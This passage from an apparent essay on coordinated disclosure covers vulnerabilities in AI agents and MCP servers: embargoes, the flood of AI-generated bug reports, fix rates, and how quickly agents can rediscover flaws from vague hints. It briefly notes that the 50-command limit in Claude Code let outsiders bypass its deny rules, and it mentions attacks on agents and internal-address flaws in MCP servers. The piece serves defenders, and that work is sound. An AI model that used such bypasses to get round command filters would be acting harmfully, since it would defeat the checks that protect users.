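Even open-by-default guidance assumes that public repositories contain no passwords, and no internal addresses or security thresholds that would make an attack much easier. This is hard to apply to agents, because their command filters consist largely of such rules, like the 50-command limit in Claude Code. Reading that limit showed outsiders how to get around the deny rules and also let them propose a fix.

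Public code is more clearly useful for verifying repairs. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to text, had a flaw that allowed requests to internal addresses. After a developer added a check, a user publicly pointed out that the check was minimal and had the same gaps as the project it relied on. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that attackers could still exploit four of 41 repaired flaws.

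Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone repairs it. Among the 53 MCP vulnerabilities in that study, those that were fixed took an average of 37.3 days. The unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their final exposure will be longer. Maintainers gave high priority to 33 of the 53 and didn't respond to three.

Owners can also use AI to search their code without publishing it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares CVE records from the first ten months of 2025 and 2026, and infers that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, rose 1.6-fold. Much of the benefit of code access may therefore be available without publication, but independent checks of the repairs require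 it.

### From a private report to updated copies

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the owner and waits an agreed time, often 90 days, before publishing the details. This wait, called an embargo, gives the owner time to release a fix first.

Anyone who finds a vulnerability first needs someone to report it to. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes 68 advisories that its researchers produced for MCP servers in about ten weeks. Most of the servers' authors were individuals, and many had no security contact or process for handling reports. The researchers used GitHub's private reporting channel where they could and otherwise opened an issue on the project's page. If that page is public, a finder can use the issue to ask for a private contact without describing the flaw.

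The owner then has to reproduce the flaw, which is harder when a model is involved. If an attack works half the time, as CAISI's did, an owner who tries it once has an even chance of seeing it fail. Five independent attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A useful report therefore gives the version, model, settings and number of successes and failures. If the flaw is in a tool, the finder can also supply a harmless test that calls the tool directly, so the result doesn't depend on the model.

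How quickly a fix protects users depends on who runs the software. OpenAI could change ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, but users of an installed agent have to wait for a release and then update. Some releases also lack security fixes that are already in the project's main code, and *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on these missing fixes. They used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, presumably for attackers too.

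When the fix is available, the owner publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and any workaround. The advisory's CVE number may come late. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a number instead of two to three days (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Attacks already under way require faster notice. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to Kimmich and John, the organisations that support open-source projects are subject to separate rules that carry no penalties.

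Projects that copied the faulty code also need the fix. A program that checks a project's listed dependencies may miss pasted code, so the finder or owner has to search for copies. Telling the maintainers of these projects before publication gives them time to prepare, but each extra recipient makes an early leak more likely. Some copies have no active maintainer. Resilient Cyber describes Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that plans to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical open-source packages.

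### Too many reports

False reports take time that maintainers need for real ones. Only about 5% of the reports that the data-transfer program curl received in 2025 proved to be real vulnerabilities, according to Lbath and colleagues. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, by curl's maintainer, Stenberg (2026), describes AI-written reports with invented functions and crashes that never happened. The curl project stopped paying for reports in February 2026. Google later stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

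Security reports have improved, but handling them is still a burden for maintainers. Stenberg says that newer reports are mostly accurate about the code, but the bugs they describe are often not vulnerabilities. Each report takes hours to days to assess, few include a fix, and several people may report the same flaw because they use the same tools. The rclone project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About 75% of them contained something that needed attention, so filtering out the rest would remove only about a quarter of the work, or less if valid reports take longer to handle.

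Finders can take some of the work off maintainers by checking reports before sending them. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Raw scanner output should not go straight to maintainers, because most of it can be false positives. ClawAudit's precision, for example, was 12%.

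Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 82 of 87 reports (94%) from Google's Big Sleep agent, whose findings were carefully selected. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 reports that a firm reviewed for Anthropic and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. The programs' reports also differ in age, severity and validity, so selection may not explain the whole difference in fix rates. Lbath and colleagues advise finders to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix.

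### What to withhold while users are exposed

An embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw before the embargo ends. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, argues that AI has made this less certain, because an agent given a rough description of a flaw can find it and write a working attack before a fix is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported the argument in October.

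Madhavapeddy, who maintains software for the OCaml programming language, received a private report of a flaw in a web library. Given only the general type of flaw, an AI agent found several related ones and produced an attack on a local server in under a minute. When Madhavapeddy posted a proposed fix for public review, requests matching the flaw reached Madhavapeddy's own website within about ten minutes.

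The agent's success is better evidence than the timing of the requests, which could be a coincidence because automated scanners constantly try common flaws of this type on websites. But attackers do sometimes work from very little information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the agent-building framework Langflow using only the advisory, before anyone had published attack code.

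Madhavapeddy also cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that attacks now begin an average of seven days before the patch. This doesn't show that patches reveal flaws, since attackers can't learn of a flaw from a patch that doesn't exist yet. Mandiant's average had already fallen from 63 days after the patch to five by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

Broader data show no clear acceleration. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. The median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But the delay is measured from the CVE record, which can appear weeks after a public fix, so the figures could miss much of the period that worries Madhavapeddy. In the same study, the median time for vendors to release a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026, so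 it would matter if attackers became even modestly faster.

The value of an embargo also depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others find 5.7% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw during a 90-day embargo would be about 1.4% (1 − 0.943^(90/365)). The duplicate reports to curl suggest the rate is now much higher for flaws that common AI tools can find. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, advises colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary and to be careful with shared AI services while drafting fixes or advisories under embargo.

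Until users have a fix, the finder should withhold working attack code, the exact input that triggers the flaw and anything that identifies the faulty component. Even an announcement without details can be risky. PentesterLab (2026) describes two recent cases in which others built attacks from only a public hint that a flaw existed, before the full details appeared. Developers can review a fix privately and publish it together with the release, which shortens the time when attackers can read the fix but users can't install it.

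PentesterLab also suggests presenting security fixes as routine changes. That could delay attackers, but users would have less reason to update quickly, and people who maintain copies of the code might not realise they need the fix. If attackers are already using a flaw, the owner should publish a workaround before the fix is ready, such as a setting that disables the affected tool.

Some owners never respond. *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace the Red, 2025), a series on flaws in coding agents, says it publicises such cases to encourage vendors to act. After the disclosure deadline, a finder can describe the risk and how to reduce it without releasing a working attack.
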